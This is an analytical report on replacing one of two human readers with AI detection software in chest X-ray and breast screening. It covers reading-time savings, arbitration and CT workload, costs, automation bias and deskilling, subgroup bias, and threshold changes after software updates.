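Reading is also only part of most doctors' jobs. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated its share of radiologists' work in Norwegian breast screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Reading took 6.5 of the 70.7 full-time posts at the country's 16 breast centres, or 9%. Replacing one of the two readers would therefore free 4.5% of the radiologists' time, before counting any extra arbitration. The saving would be larger for a Japanese service whose doctors do little except read screening films, and very small for a hospital doctor who reads them once a week.

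### 100,000 films at the Ishikawa rates

Two doctors make 200,000 reads of 100,000 films. If software replaces one of them, 100,000 reads remain. At the false-mark rates Yoshida's group measured, there would also be 6,500 arbitrations with Software B or 14,700 with Software C. If each arbitration took as long as an ordinary read, the programme would save 47% of its reading time with Software B or 43% with Software C.

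These arbitration figures are upper bounds for films like those in the study, because a film with several marks needs only one arbitration. Real lesions would add few arbitrations, since the Ishikawa doctors refer only about 900 people per 100,000 films. But software in daily use has marked more films. In Tochigi's municipal lung cancer screening, it marked the films of 16.1% of people. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that Lunit's software marked the films of about 20% of 3,113 people at three Korean health-screening centres, using a threshold that had given 95% sensitivity in internal tests.

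Without arbitration, the OR rule would turn every false mark into a recall. Ishikawa's referrals would rise from about 900 to between 7,000 and 16,000 per 100,000 films.

A more sensitive setting also takes more time. Choosing Software C over Software B would add up to 8,200 false marks and find about 130 more of the 900 lesions that doctors refer. That is roughly 60 arbitrations for each extra lesion, and the remaining doctor would have found some of those lesions anyway.

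### When arbitration uses up the saving

Two Korean studies suggest that a radiologist takes about 15 seconds to read a chest film without software. Kim and colleagues measured a median of 14 seconds in screening. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 14.8 seconds in a hospital. The table uses 15 seconds per reading to show how total reading time changes when software replaces one of two doctors.

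| Extra films sent to arbitration | 15 seconds each | 1 minute each | 2 minutes each | Saving disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (Software B) | 47% less | 37% less | 24% less | 3.8 minutes |
| 14.7% (Software C) | 43% less | 21% less | 9% more | 1.7 minutes |
| 16.1% (Tochigi's rate) | 42% less | 18% less | 14% more | 1.6 minutes |
| 20% (Korean centres' rate) | 40% less | 10% less | 30% more | 1.3 minutes |

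The last two rows are slightly too pessimistic, because two doctors would have disagreed about some of those films anyway. If an ordinary read takes 30 seconds, perhaps because the doctor compares the film with earlier ones, the times in the last column double.

A committee could easily use up the whole saving. Norwegian radiologists discuss a disputed mammogram for an average of 2 minutes 12 seconds, with two or three of them present, or about five and a half minutes of doctors' time. If chest films took as long, even Software B would create more work than it saved. They may be quicker to settle, but to save time a programme should still give the marks to one doctor who has the earlier films at hand. Tokyo's rules already allow the senior of the two readers to do this alone.

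Total reading time also doesn't show who does the work. If Software C replaced the first readers in Ishikawa and the specialists spent a minute on each of its false marks, the total would fall by 21%, but the two specialists' reading time would rise by 59%.

Software that looks for more kinds of disease disagrees with the human reader more often, which leaves less time for each arbitration. In the LungIMPACT trial, the software checked for 29 kinds of finding and disagreed with the human report on 30.3% of films. At that rate, with 15-second reads, the saving would disappear if each arbitration took more than about 50 seconds. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81% of them. (The published total of 6,750 actionable cases seems to include 1,756 that nobody reviewed.) Family doctors had referred these patients for X-rays, so screening would probably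 produce fewer disagreements. Readers in the trial told Woznitza and colleagues that they could dismiss most false marks quickly.

### Three ways to handle the marks

The table compares how long 100,000 films would take with three ways of using the software: blind reading followed by arbitration, assisted reading, and a post-report check done in batches.

| Arrangement | Time assumed | Doctors' hours | Saving |
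|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors, no software | 15 seconds per read | 833 | none |
| One doctor and software read independently, and a doctor arbitrates | 15 seconds per read, 1 minute for each of 6,500 to 14,700 marks | 525–662 | 21–37% |
| One doctor reads with the marks in view and decides | 18 to 20 seconds per read | 500–556 | 33–40% |
| One doctor reads, then a doctor checks flagged reports | 15 seconds per read, 3 seconds for each of 21,100 flags | 434 | 48% |

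These times come from different countries and readers, so small differences between the rows mean little. The hours also don't show how many lesions each arrangement would find.

Reading with the marks in view is probably closest to what Yoshida and colleagues propose, since their software would read first and a specialist second. They expect this to reduce workload, but they did not measure reading time. In Kim's study, radiologists read this way and called 343 of the marked films normal. The marks did not lead to a large increase in referrals, as the radiologists recommended further tests for 1.2% of people, compared with 1.5% before the software was introduced, a difference that could be due to chance.

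The batch check seems to take the least work because the reviewer spent so little time on each flag. Topff and colleagues explain that the reviewer worked through a list on a purpose-built platform and rejected most flags immediately, writing a comment only when a finding seemed important. Three seconds per flag is enough to dismiss an obvious mistake but may not be enough to recognise a faint tumour. A hospital would also have to pay for the reviewer's time or free up one of its own staff.

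Fewer flags would make the batch check more practical. Topff's group cites a hospital that used a similar check on emergency CT scans to look only for unreported nodules larger than 6 millimetres. The check flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists added to the reports for 34 of them. Chest films are harder to read than CT scans, so a check on chest films is unlikely to do as well. The CT result still suggests looking for a few important findings instead of everything the software can detect.

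### Whether the marks speed up reading

Kim and colleagues compared reading times without software in November 2019 and with it in August 2020. The median rose from 14 to 19 seconds. Their paper also gives an adjusted increase of 0.2 seconds for normal films, but the underlying figures make sense only as proportions. If they are proportions, normal films took about 20% longer with software and abnormal films took about 15% less time. Most screening films are normal, so the software slowed readers overall.

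Shin's hospital study found the opposite. Eleven radiologists read films with the software's results for two months and without them for another two. Average reading time for 18,680 films fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds with the software. All of the saving came from films on which the software found nothing, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Films with a mark took 18.4 seconds without the software and 18.6 with it.

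If those figures held in a screening programme where the software marked 20% of films, each reader would save about 1.8 seconds per film, or 12%. That is similar to LPIXEL's 9.6% and much less than removing a reader could save. Shin's group suggests that its result may differ from Kim's because it used newer software, which labelled and scored each finding. Radiologists could also see the scores on their worklist and may have picked easier films in the months with software. The researchers left out the 12% of films that took longer than 51 seconds, which probably included some of the hardest disputes over marks.

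*Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* reports a smaller test in which three readers' average time fell from 13.4 to 10.6 seconds. But Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are true.

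Software seems to save more time by drafting the report than by marking the image. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight Singapore radiologists reported 1,054 films twice, at least four weeks apart. The first time, they worked as usual. The second time, software sorted the films by urgency and suggested findings for the report. The median time per film fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal films.

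The radiologists had seen the films before and had to use the reporting tool, so routine use might save less. They removed at least one suggestion from 47% of reports, so they were not simply accepting what the tool suggested. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes another study of drafted chest reports, in which reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. One of that study's researchers worked for the software's developer. Screening would benefit less from drafting, because a reader who records only a category for a normal film has little to write.

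*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models radiologists' future hours, assumes that detection software will cut the time spent interpreting radiographs by 5%, and that letting software handle some radiographs without a person will cut the need for human reading by 40%. These figures are assumptions, so they aren't evidence that either saving will happen.

Letting software clear films also saves a smaller share of reading time than of films, because the films it clears are the quickest to read. In German breast screening, software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the others, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Clearing the tagged examinations without a human read would therefore save about 43% of the reading time.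 This gap doesn't arise when software replaces a second reader, because it takes over the easy and hard films alike.

### What extra recalls do to CT

Norwegian radiologists spend about an hour on each recalled woman, and Hovda and colleagues allow a minute for each read. One extra recall for every 60 women screened would therefore cancel the saving from removing a reader. In their example, a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% adds 4.6 full-time posts of work, more than the 3.3 the software saves.

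Chest screening has a similar margin. The NELSON researchers' estimate for second reads of CT scans works out at about 15 minutes per scan, 60 times as long as a 15-second chest read. If every recall led to a CT scan, one extra recall per 60 films would use up the doctors' time the software had saved. Under the OR rule, Software B's 6,500 false marks could add about 1,600 hours of CT reading while saving 417 hours of chest film reading. Radiologists would do most of that extra work, often at a different hospital from the screening, so the screening service might record a saving while the local CT department fell behind.

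Arbitration prevents most of this. Experts in LungIMPACT recommended CT for suspected lung cancer or a nodule in 1,231 of the 26,505 disagreements they reviewed, or about one in 22. Some of those patients would have gone for a scan anyway because of the original report. In Sheffield, Maiter and colleagues found that 70% of the software's 943 false positives were normal anatomy, which a doctor can often dismiss quickly.

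Some extra scans, though, result from better detection. *AI Improves Detection of Lung Nodules on Chest X-ray*, in Applied Radiation Oncology, gives detection rates from Nam's Korean trial that would mean 340 more people per 100,000 with nodules that need follow-up. That is a large increase for a programme that now refers 900, and scanning and monitoring these people adds work even if false alarms don't increase.

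Software does not necessarily help doctors avoid CT, either. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested emergency physicians in an online simulation, using films that might show pneumothorax, which is air leaking around the lung. With the software, the physicians ordered CT for different cases but did not order fewer scans.

CT scans may also be hard to get. In England, the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025, according to Woznitza and colleagues, although the national lung cancer pathway calls for one within 72 hours of an abnormal X-ray. In *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules*, scanning every outpatient whose X-ray the software had marked would have required about 1,100 more scans. Of those who were scanned, 28.5% had no nodule.

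### Cost per film and cost per case

The nearest economic study of replacing one of two readers comes from breast screening. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) modelled the British programme using results from a large prospective trial. Replacing one reader saved £31.07 over a lifetime for each woman invited and added 0.00019 quality-adjusted life years, equivalent to about an hour and 40 minutes in good health. Using software alone saved £159.55, with a smaller health gain. Most of these savings can't come from reading, because if a read takes a minute, removing one would save £31 only if a radiologist cost more than £1,800 an hour. The rest presumably comes from changes in later tests and treatment, which would be different for chest disease.

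British evidence on chest films is less favourable. Drawing on a trial in the Grampian region, SHTG (2024), Scotland's health technology assessment group, found that software-assisted reading cost more than the usual pathway. Woznitza and colleagues put the extra cost at £3.59 per film. The software accounts for only part of this, because the hospitals had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway. England's £21 million fund for diagnostic AI paid for chest software at 66 hospital trusts, about £320,000 each, although Ramsay (2026) notes that little is known about the software's effectiveness or cost.

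How much software saves in tuberculosis screening can depend on how long a radiologist is assumed to spend on each film. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an Indian radiologist costs 100 rupees ($1.20) per film, compared with 30 rupees for qXR and 22 for Genki, the two software products studied. The radiologist's figure assumes five minutes per film. At one minute, the same salaries and overheads come to about 33 rupees, hardly more than qXR.

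The cost per film also depends on volume. Genki's licences, equipment and servers are mostly fixed costs, which six centres in Tamil Nadu spread over 93,486 films. If they had screened a tenth as many people, the cost would have been more than 180 rupees per film. Such software could therefore be cheap for a large screening service but more expensive than paying a doctor for a small clinic.

A Philippine analysis found a much smaller difference once it included the whole screening programme. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* reports that each year of healthy life saved cost 43,376 pesos with software and 47,667 with human readers. The same review cites retrospective studies in which software cut laboratory tests by over 60% while still catching more than 90% of cases. In a programme that would otherwise give everyone a sputum test, software can save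 money by reducing tests, even if it saves no reading time.

*Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* reports that in Nigeria, X-rays read by software found more tuberculosis, at a lower cost per case, than asking people about symptoms. The software did not replace a second reader there, so the result supports buying an X-ray machine and software where there is neither. It is little help in judging whether a Japanese service would save money by replacing a doctor with software.

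## How people read when the other reader is a machine

Software saves time in double reading only if doctors dismiss most of its false marks within seconds. Doctors who do this for months may start dismissing correct marks too. The opposite error is automation bias, accepting a machine's result despite evidence against it. A reader can do this by accepting a false mark, or by passing a film as normal because the software marked nothing. Two reads protect a patient only if each is a real judgement, so that protection is lost when a reader just follows the software, even though the record still shows two reads.

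### Following software that is wrong

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest films four times, at least a month apart. Half the films showed lung cancer, and the radiologists had to decide who needed a CT scan. They worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from real AI programs. The researchers had made up these results and made 12 of them wrong on purpose, labelling four films with cancer "normal" and eight films without cancer "abnormal". The table shows how the radiologists did on those 12 films.

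| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy people referred for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result to be deleted from the patient's record | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result to be kept in the record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result to be kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The miss rates come from only four films and five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who had partly guessed the study's purpose. The increase after the first session is therefore much more certain than the differences between the last three. When the software's result was correct, the radiologists did better than they had without the software.

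*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with a category suggested by what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

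*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a much lower figure for specialists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 estimates made with software, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one 38 times, or 7%, and a wrong answer to a correct one 29 times. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the software was right, so it understates how often wrong advice persuaded people. Time pressure did not make specialists abandon correct answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

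Readers can also describe an image correctly and still follow the software when deciding how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists categorised some cases correctly despite a wrong risk estimate from the software. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. An audit of only the recorded findings would miss these changes.

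### Dismissing software that is right

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a procedure like Japan's "open" method, in which the second reader sees the first reader's findings before deciding the result. Four radiologists in France acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A random draw determined whether the first reader was software or one of five radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. The first reader's marks looked the same whether they came from software or a radiologist.

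The second readers were more critical of the software than of human first readers. When first reads were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was software, mainly because the second readers removed more of its false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 correct software marks, about one in 12, and no correct marks from human first readers.

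On their own, the software and the human first readers each had a sensitivity of about 84%. After the second read, sensitivity was 85.2% when the software had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. The second readers had some reason to be sceptical of the software, since its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

They also made the opposite error, accepting 201 of the first readers' 394 false alarms and correcting only nine of the software's 42 false marks on harmless masses. These false marks on masses may be the closest equivalent to a false mark on a lung nodule.

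The radiologists in Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial were also reluctant to recall women whom only the software had flagged, although such recalls found cancer more often than recalls that began with one radiologist. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 13% of the software-only recalls found invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of those that began with one radiologist. The extra cancers were therefore not all early changes confined to the milk ducts.

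### Weighing two opinions of one film

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 radiologists combined software's output with their own judgment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists assessed chest films from a set of 324 patients, sometimes with the software's estimated probability of each finding. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

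The software alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the software's, but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the software rated a finding as very unlikely, and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

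According to Agarwal's group, this happened because the radiologists gave the software's assessment too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both were based on the same film.

Treating the two opinions as independent can badly mislead a reader. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a doctor sees a shadow that is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The chance of disease is then about 9%. If the software marks the film because of the same shadow, the doctor has learned almost nothing new. But a doctor who counts the mark as separate evidence of the same strength would put the chance at about 50%.

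Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to software alone, and few to a radiologist using software. This is evidence against assisted reading more than against a machine second reader. In independent double reading, a rule combines the two verdicts, so the first doctor never has to weigh them, although an arbitrator still does.

Their result may not apply to nodules. The main analysis covered hazy shadows and abnormalities of the heart and mediastinum, and the radiologists saw probabilities but no marks on the image. Nam's Korean trial, which did find a benefit from assisted reading, was about nodules.

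Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 of the same radiologists to see who benefited. When radiologists judged whether a film was abnormal, the effect of AI assistance on their individual average error ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6 on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit. The accuracy of the software mattered more. Across all findings, AI estimates within 20 points of the reference answer reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points, while estimates more than 80 points away increased it by 16.8.

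Weaker readers did not reliably gain more from the software. When Yu's group measured skill and benefit on the same films, weaker readers seemed to gain the most, but the pattern disappeared when the two measurements used different films. A reader who does badly on some films partly through bad luck will usually do better on them next time, with or without software. Other studies that report larger gains for weaker readers may have the same flaw. All of Yu's readers were radiologists, though, so doctors from other specialties could still gain more than the radiologists did.

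### Why rare disease makes both errors more likely

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but laboratory experiments have found the same effect.

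Being more cautious when disease is rare is partly rational. The odds that a person is ill after a reader has seen the film are:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a film's appearance is in people with cancer as in healthy people. Suppose a reader thinks missing one cancer is as bad as recalling 50 healthy people, and so recalls anyone whose odds of cancer are better than 1 to 50. In a test where half the films show cancer, the odds start at 1 to 1, so even a film that looks fairly normal justifies a recall. At Tochigi's lung cancer rate, the odds start at about 1 to 1,250, so the likelihood ratio has to be above about 25.

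Because disease is rare in screening, readers also learn to dismiss the software's marks. Even if Tochigi's software marked all 64 cancers that municipal screening found in 2023, about 200 people had a marked film for each cancer, so a doctor who dismissed every mark would nearly always be right.

A doctor who trusted the software on every unmarked film would be right even more often. If the software had missed 30% of the 64 cancers, about one unmarked film in 3,400 would have shown a cancer. A Tochigi doctor takes six or seven weeks to read that many films and might not notice the cancer, so readers get very little experience of the software's misses. In the experiments by Bernstein and Dratsch, the software was wrong much more often, and readers still followed it.

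### Whether readers relax

Doctors who know that software will also read a film might search it less thoroughly, even if they can't see the software's result. Trust in software can grow quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all of them.

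Agreement rates alone can't show whether the radiologists learned when the software was right or stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to detect a few extra misreadings. The radiologists could see the software's results, so the study doesn't show how they read when they know software will also read the film but can't see its results. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the software's results, but the trial had no comparison group whose mammograms the software did not read.

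A modest loss of care by the reader could cancel the benefit of adding software. In Ohlmann-Knafo's test, readers found 66% of nodules and the software caught 42% of those they missed. If arbitrators accepted only half of those catches, as the radiologists in Hwang's study did, the reader and software together would find 73%. If the reader became less careful and found only 57%, the two together would find 66%, the same as the careful reader alone. A drop of nine percentage points is plausible, since the miss rates in Evans's two settings differed by 18. The loss would be smaller if the less careful reader mostly missed easy nodules, because the software would catch more of those.

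### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on software for years might become worse at reading without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that began using detection software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and the study included only examinations done without software. The doctors found adenomas (polyps that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

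Zhou points out that this was an observational study and that the patients before and after differed in ways statistical adjustment may not fully correct. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many polyps they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas.

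*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. However, some doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small change.

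The Polish doctors were still using software in some other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen's group suggests that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in examinations without software, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden one.

These findings are weak evidence about chest films, because a colonoscopist steers a camera while a film reader searches a still image. The Polish result still matters for any service whose doctors use software for some films and not others. Tochigi's doctors, for instance, look for tuberculosis without the software.

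### Blinding, reading order and test films

Hiding the software's result until the doctor has recorded a verdict prevents automation bias in the first read. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of the benefit. Radiologists missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time when they saw no software result, and 21% to 33% of the time when they saw a wrong one. But a doctor who reads without the software also gets no help from its correct marks, so the programme needs an arbitrator to consider them afterwards, and the arbitrator can still accept a wrong result or dismiss a correct one.

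An arbitrator has to see a mark but doesn't have to know whether a person or software made it. Sossavi and colleagues tested hiding the source, and it did not help. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 13.6% of cases when they did not know whether the first reader was human, and in 19.1% when they did. They dismissed correct software marks about as often either way, seven times when they knew the source and six when they did not. But each reader read only 220 women's mammograms. Doctors who had already dismissed thousands of false marks might react worse to the label "AI".

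Tochigi shows doctors the marks only after they have looked at the image unaided. This is a weaker form of blinding, because the doctor can still revise the result. In one of their three designs, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists record an unaided assessment before seeing the software's estimate. They found no evidence that the order affected accuracy. Recording the first assessment would still be worthwhile, because a supervisor could then see how often each doctor changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

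Small changes to how software presents its results might also help. Radiologists in Bernstein's experiment missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, perhaps because they spent less effort on the marked films and had more attention for the others. But that session always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When the radiologists thought the software's result would be deleted, they made slightly fewer needless referrals. Bernstein's group suspects that people hesitate to contradict a result that stays on file. *The message matters* reports that changing the software's message affects how many rare cancers people find.

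Programmes could also insert films with known answers and tell readers how they did. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening, people missed more weapons when weapons were rare. Blocks in which half the bags held a weapon and people got feedback prevented this, but they also led to more false alarms, and their effect wears off within a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether one reader with inserted cases could match two readers for the same amount of work. Volunteers without medical training searched for letters in one experiment and for tumour-like blurs in another. The inserted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without one did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe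 advised against a clinical trial.

Test films may be more useful for measuring readers than for improving them. When Evans and colleagues inserted cases at the hospital, none of the radiologists reported noticing. A chest programme could do the same with films on which the software had missed a visible tumour, to find out how often each doctor missed it too. One such film a week would add about 0.2% to a Tochigi doctor's reading. After a year, the programme would know the doctor's miss rate to within about 13 percentage points, close enough to identify a reader who had largely stopped looking at unmarked films.

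## How a software reader fails, and who answers for it

Software that misses a tumour on a film will miss it every time it reads that film, and it will tend to miss similar tumours in other people. Doctors have blind spots too, but not all the same ones. If one of Tochigi's 12 doctors got worse at spotting nodules, about a twelfth of the service's reads would be affected. If software did one of the two reads and had the same fault, half the reads would be affected, as they would at every other service that used that version in the same way.

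The advantage of this repetition is that once somebody finds the fault, the service can run its old films through a corrected version and work out whom it affected. After a doctor's bad month, someone would have to read all the films again. Finding the fault is harder, because an unmarked film looks the same whether the software is right or wrong.

### Patients whose films it reads less well

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 707,626 images from three large public collections and counted how often the networks labelled a film "no finding" when the patient's record showed disease. In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, this happened more often to women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance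 for people with low incomes. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the networks were more likely to label them healthy, not just less accurate for them. In another collection, this happened most often to men and people over 80, although very few patients were that old.

The networks may have learned some of the doctors' own habits, because they were trained on labels that programs had extracted from doctors' written reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a gap remains in a newer model, whose rate of passing diseased films as normal differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

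These were research networks, but commercial tuberculosis software has similar problems. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested a product from the Dutch company Delft Imaging on films from 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. On the ranking scale, where 1 is perfect, version 7 scored 0.92 for people under 35 and 0.79 for people of 60 or over. It scored 0.89 for people who had never had tuberculosis and 0.76 for people who had, probably because old scars look like new disease. To clear 70% of people without tuberculosis, a programme would need a threshold of 21 out of 100 for those who had never had it and 61 for those who had, so a single threshold for both groups is a poor compromise.

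Buyers can rarely use published studies to check for such gaps. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found 545 studies of commercial radiology products, of which only 77 gave results by sex, age or ethnicity together with the number of patients in each group. An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group. If a product catches 84% of cases and women are 47% of the patients, it could be catching as few as 66% of the cases in women.

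The groups are hard to study in screening because so few people are ill. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 85,000 people of each sex if 0.2% have tuberculosis and the software catches 90% of cases. For breast screening, Kelly and colleagues suggest 150 to 200 cancers in each group. Finding that many lung cancers at Tochigi's rate would take 185,000 to 246,000 people per group, more than the whole service screens in a year.

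### New machines and poor films

Replacing an X-ray machine can change how the software behaves, even if the software stays the same. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's mammography program would have recalled 6.3% of women on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on a newer one from the same manufacturer. Even after the researchers reset the threshold during their live test, the software flagged 6.7% of women at one service and 10% at the other, compared with 4.7% for the first readers.

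Chest software seems at least as sensitive to equipment. Nzimande and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases ranged from 7 to 39 across the five X-ray machines in their data. The lowest and highest thresholds are based on only 48 and 17 cases, and each machine was used on different people, so the machines may not explain the whole difference. But a service that applied one threshold to all five could easily miss far more disease at some sites than at others.

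Poor films cause both kinds of error. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Offline CNN Framework Utilizing Multi-View Chest X-Rays* describes a research network that mistook prominent blood vessels and badly exposed lungs for disease. It also missed small pockets of leaked air on films from portable machines. Metal objects such as heart-monitor leads, surgical wires and nipple markers did not mislead the software in the cases shown in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*. The same paper warns that studies often leave out difficult films, so published accuracy may be based on better images than a mobile screening van produces.

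### Films outside the permitted use

A manufacturer specifies which images its software may read and which findings the software looks for. Google's program, for example, does not accept mammograms with breast implants or extra views. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, about 7% of women still needed two human readers because the software could not accept their images. Chest services would have their own exclusions, which for the tuberculosis products include children under 15.

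A film that the software rejects is safe as long as the service notices. The worklist has to distinguish films in which the software found nothing from films it did not read, or a doctor may take a missing result for a normal one. Disease outside the product's scope is harder to handle because the software accepts the film and leaves it unmarked, as Samsung's nodule program did with 14 large masses in Sheffield.

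The software can also mark one finding correctly and miss another on the same film. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, describe a 58-year-old woman under follow-up for bladder cancer. The software correctly marked a hazy patch in her right lung but missed a visible nodule in her left. A service that recorded only "flagged" or "not flagged" would count that film as a success.

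### The same threshold after an update

*CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) tested three successive versions of the Delft product on the same films of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The versions were about equally good at ranking films but distributed their scores differently across the 100-point scale. The middle columns show the results each version would have given at a threshold of 40.

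| Version | Tuberculosis caught at 40 | People sent for a sputum test at 40 | Threshold closest to the radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.8% | 27.0% | 40 |
| 6 | 88.9% | 45.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 66.7% | 10.3% | 20 |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would have missed 22 more of the 99 cases. Its laboratory would have had far fewer samples to test, which might have looked like an improvement. The true sensitivities are probably lower, because people with no symptoms and clear-looking films did not have a sputum test.

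An update can also make the software flag too many people. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions on films from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. At the old threshold, the new version found 17 more cases but would have required testing 36% more people, and specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. After the researchers raised the threshold from 0.217 to 0.480, the new version found as many cases as the old one with about 4% more tests.

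Newer versions are often better, so services shouldn't refuse all updates. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, found that new versions of two tuberculosis products ranked films more accurately than the old ones. Services do need to know what has changed, because a retrained network may need a new threshold, while a faster display needs little testing. Fehr's group complains that manufacturers treat this information as a trade secret.

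### Testing on the programme's own films

A service can find many of these faults before the software affects anyone by testing it on old films from people whose later health is known. JIRA, the Japanese imaging industry's association, told the government that most published tests used hospital images and that there was too little evidence from screening films. A local test would add to that evidence.

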